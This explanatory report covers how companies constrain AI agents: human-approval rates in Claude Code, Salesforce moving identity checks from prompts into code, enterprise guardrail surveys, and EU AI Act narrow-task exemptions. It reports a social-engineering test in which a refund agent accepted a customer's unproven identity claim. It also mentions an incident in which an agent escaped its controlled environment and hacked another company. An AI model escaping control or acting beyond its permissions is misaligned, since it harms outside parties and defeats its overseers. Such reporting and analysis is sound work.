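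Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. This could mean that nearly all the requests were safe or that users weren't reading them. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

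An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing human approval with that check by default. The change may have made the system safer, since human approval had caught so little. The result warrants some caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers were not protecting their own files. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

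A human gate seems to work better when people have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but the rejections at least suggest that people read the plans. For the invoice company, this favours having a clerk check 50 changes of bank details a month rather than approve 20,000 payments.

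A company can misread its own approval records. A manager who sees that clerks approve 97% of new vendors may conclude that the approval step is unnecessary, when the clerks may have stopped checking. Planting a few fake vendors among the real ones would help the company find out whether they still check.

### Salesforce moves rules from prompts into code

Salesforce tightened the constraints on agents in its Agentforce platform. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test in early 2025 in which an engineer told a refund agent about "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund.

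Salesforce concluded that an instruction in a prompt could not guarantee the check, so it moved the check into code. The refund step now runs only after a verification function reports success, whatever the customer has told the model. Mui suggests asking how much room for interpretation is acceptable at each step. The model can have a lot of freedom in how it words a request for an order number, but should have none in deciding whether a customer has proved their identity.

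Tighter rules did not always help. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes a customer service agent that started recommending competitors' software. Salesforce told the agent never to mention another company's product, but this made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company then replaced the ban with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while still acting as a Salesforce employee. Salesforce was again relying on a prompt, which is reasonable here because a clumsy recommendation usually does less harm than a refund to a fraudster.

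These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, but outside reporting broadly supports them. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) covered the launch of Agent Script, a programming language meant to give customers "more determinism and more control". The Information reported that Salesforce executives told customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on LLMs. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. According to The Information, models given more than eight instructions began to leave some out.

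Salesforce denied that it had lost trust in LLMs. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, an executive in the company's AI business, told Morgan that it wanted more control over complex processes, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in fields such as finance and healthcare.

The reporting confirms that Salesforce changed its product and its message. But the reasons come from executives, and neither Salesforce nor the reporters give error rates from before and after the change. The limit of eight instructions dates from around the end of 2025, and current models can probably follow more. Salesforce seems to regard the tightening as temporary, since it compares agents to interns who will get more flexible scripts as they prove reliable.

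### Companies that kept their agents on a short lead

By September 2026, other companies were limiting their agents too. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes firms that restrict what agents can do, which systems they can reach and when a person must step in. The article opens with a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But it describes a more ordinary worry for most businesses, that an unpredictable system with access to important operations will make a bad decision.

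The article also cites a survey of 500 large organisations by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 16% said their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents.

This is good evidence of caution, but it doesn't show that many companies loosened their constraints and then tightened them again, because a company that never gave its agents much freedom would give the same answers. Infosys also sells services to companies adopting AI, so it has an interest in describing these obstacles as problems to solve.

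### The narrow-task exemption in the EU AI Act

Law can give companies another reason to keep a model's job narrow. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A workflow that sorts job applications could fall into this category, but paying a company's invoices is not on the list.

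Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets one of four conditions, one of which is that it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of where the boundary lies:

| Probably exempt | Not exempt as a narrow task |
|---|---|
| Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking applicants |
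| Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Marking exact duplicates | Suggesting whether an applicant is credible |

A company can't gain the exemption just by splitting a system into small steps or adding human approval. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about a person, they count as one system under the draft. Suppose one LLM step extracts qualifications from a résumé and another scores the candidate. The extraction step might be exempt on its own, but the combined system would not be.

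The exemption also never applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting who will do a job well is profiling, though sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily. A model may therefore be high-risk in law even if engineers have constrained it to answer only "shortlist" or "reject".

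The system's provider, usually the company that develops it, decides whether the exemption applies. The provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that recent changes to the law simplified this registration but kept it mandatory. Authorities can review the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

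Loosening a constraint can also change who is responsible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that, under the Act, a company may take on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system it bought in a way that makes the system high-risk. This could happen to an employer that bought a tool for filing résumés and began using it to rank candidates.

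For now, the incentive is weaker than it looks. The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the duties for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

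### Who pays for the errors

The cases differ in what prompted the change and in who would pay if it went wrong.

| Case | What changed | Trigger | Who bears the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's bots | The agency dropped its monitoring rules | Workload | The agency and people whose records the bots handle |
| Claude Code | An automated check replaced human approval by default | Users approved almost everything | Mostly users and their employers |
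| Salesforce's refund agent | Code took over the identity check | An internal test | The business that pays the refund |
| Salesforce's service agent | A strict ban, then a looser instruction | Advice that helped competitors, then unhelpful answers | Salesforce, then its customers |
| Hiring systems under the EU AI Act | Legal duties from December 2027 | Risk to people's rights | Job applicants, and providers if authorities fine them |

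Salesforce had a reason to tighten its agents, since a wrong refund costs its customers money and a recommendation for a competitor loses Salesforce sales. A job applicant rejected by mistake can't put similar pressure on the employer to fix its software, and may never learn that a model made the mistake. These cases suggest that organisations correct errors faster when the errors cost them money, but there are too few to establish a general rule, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

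The same conflict can arise inside one company. If the invoice department gets credit for saving 400 hours while fraud losses come out of another budget, it has a reason to let the model change bank details. The company could require the manager responsible for those losses to approve giving the model that permission as well.
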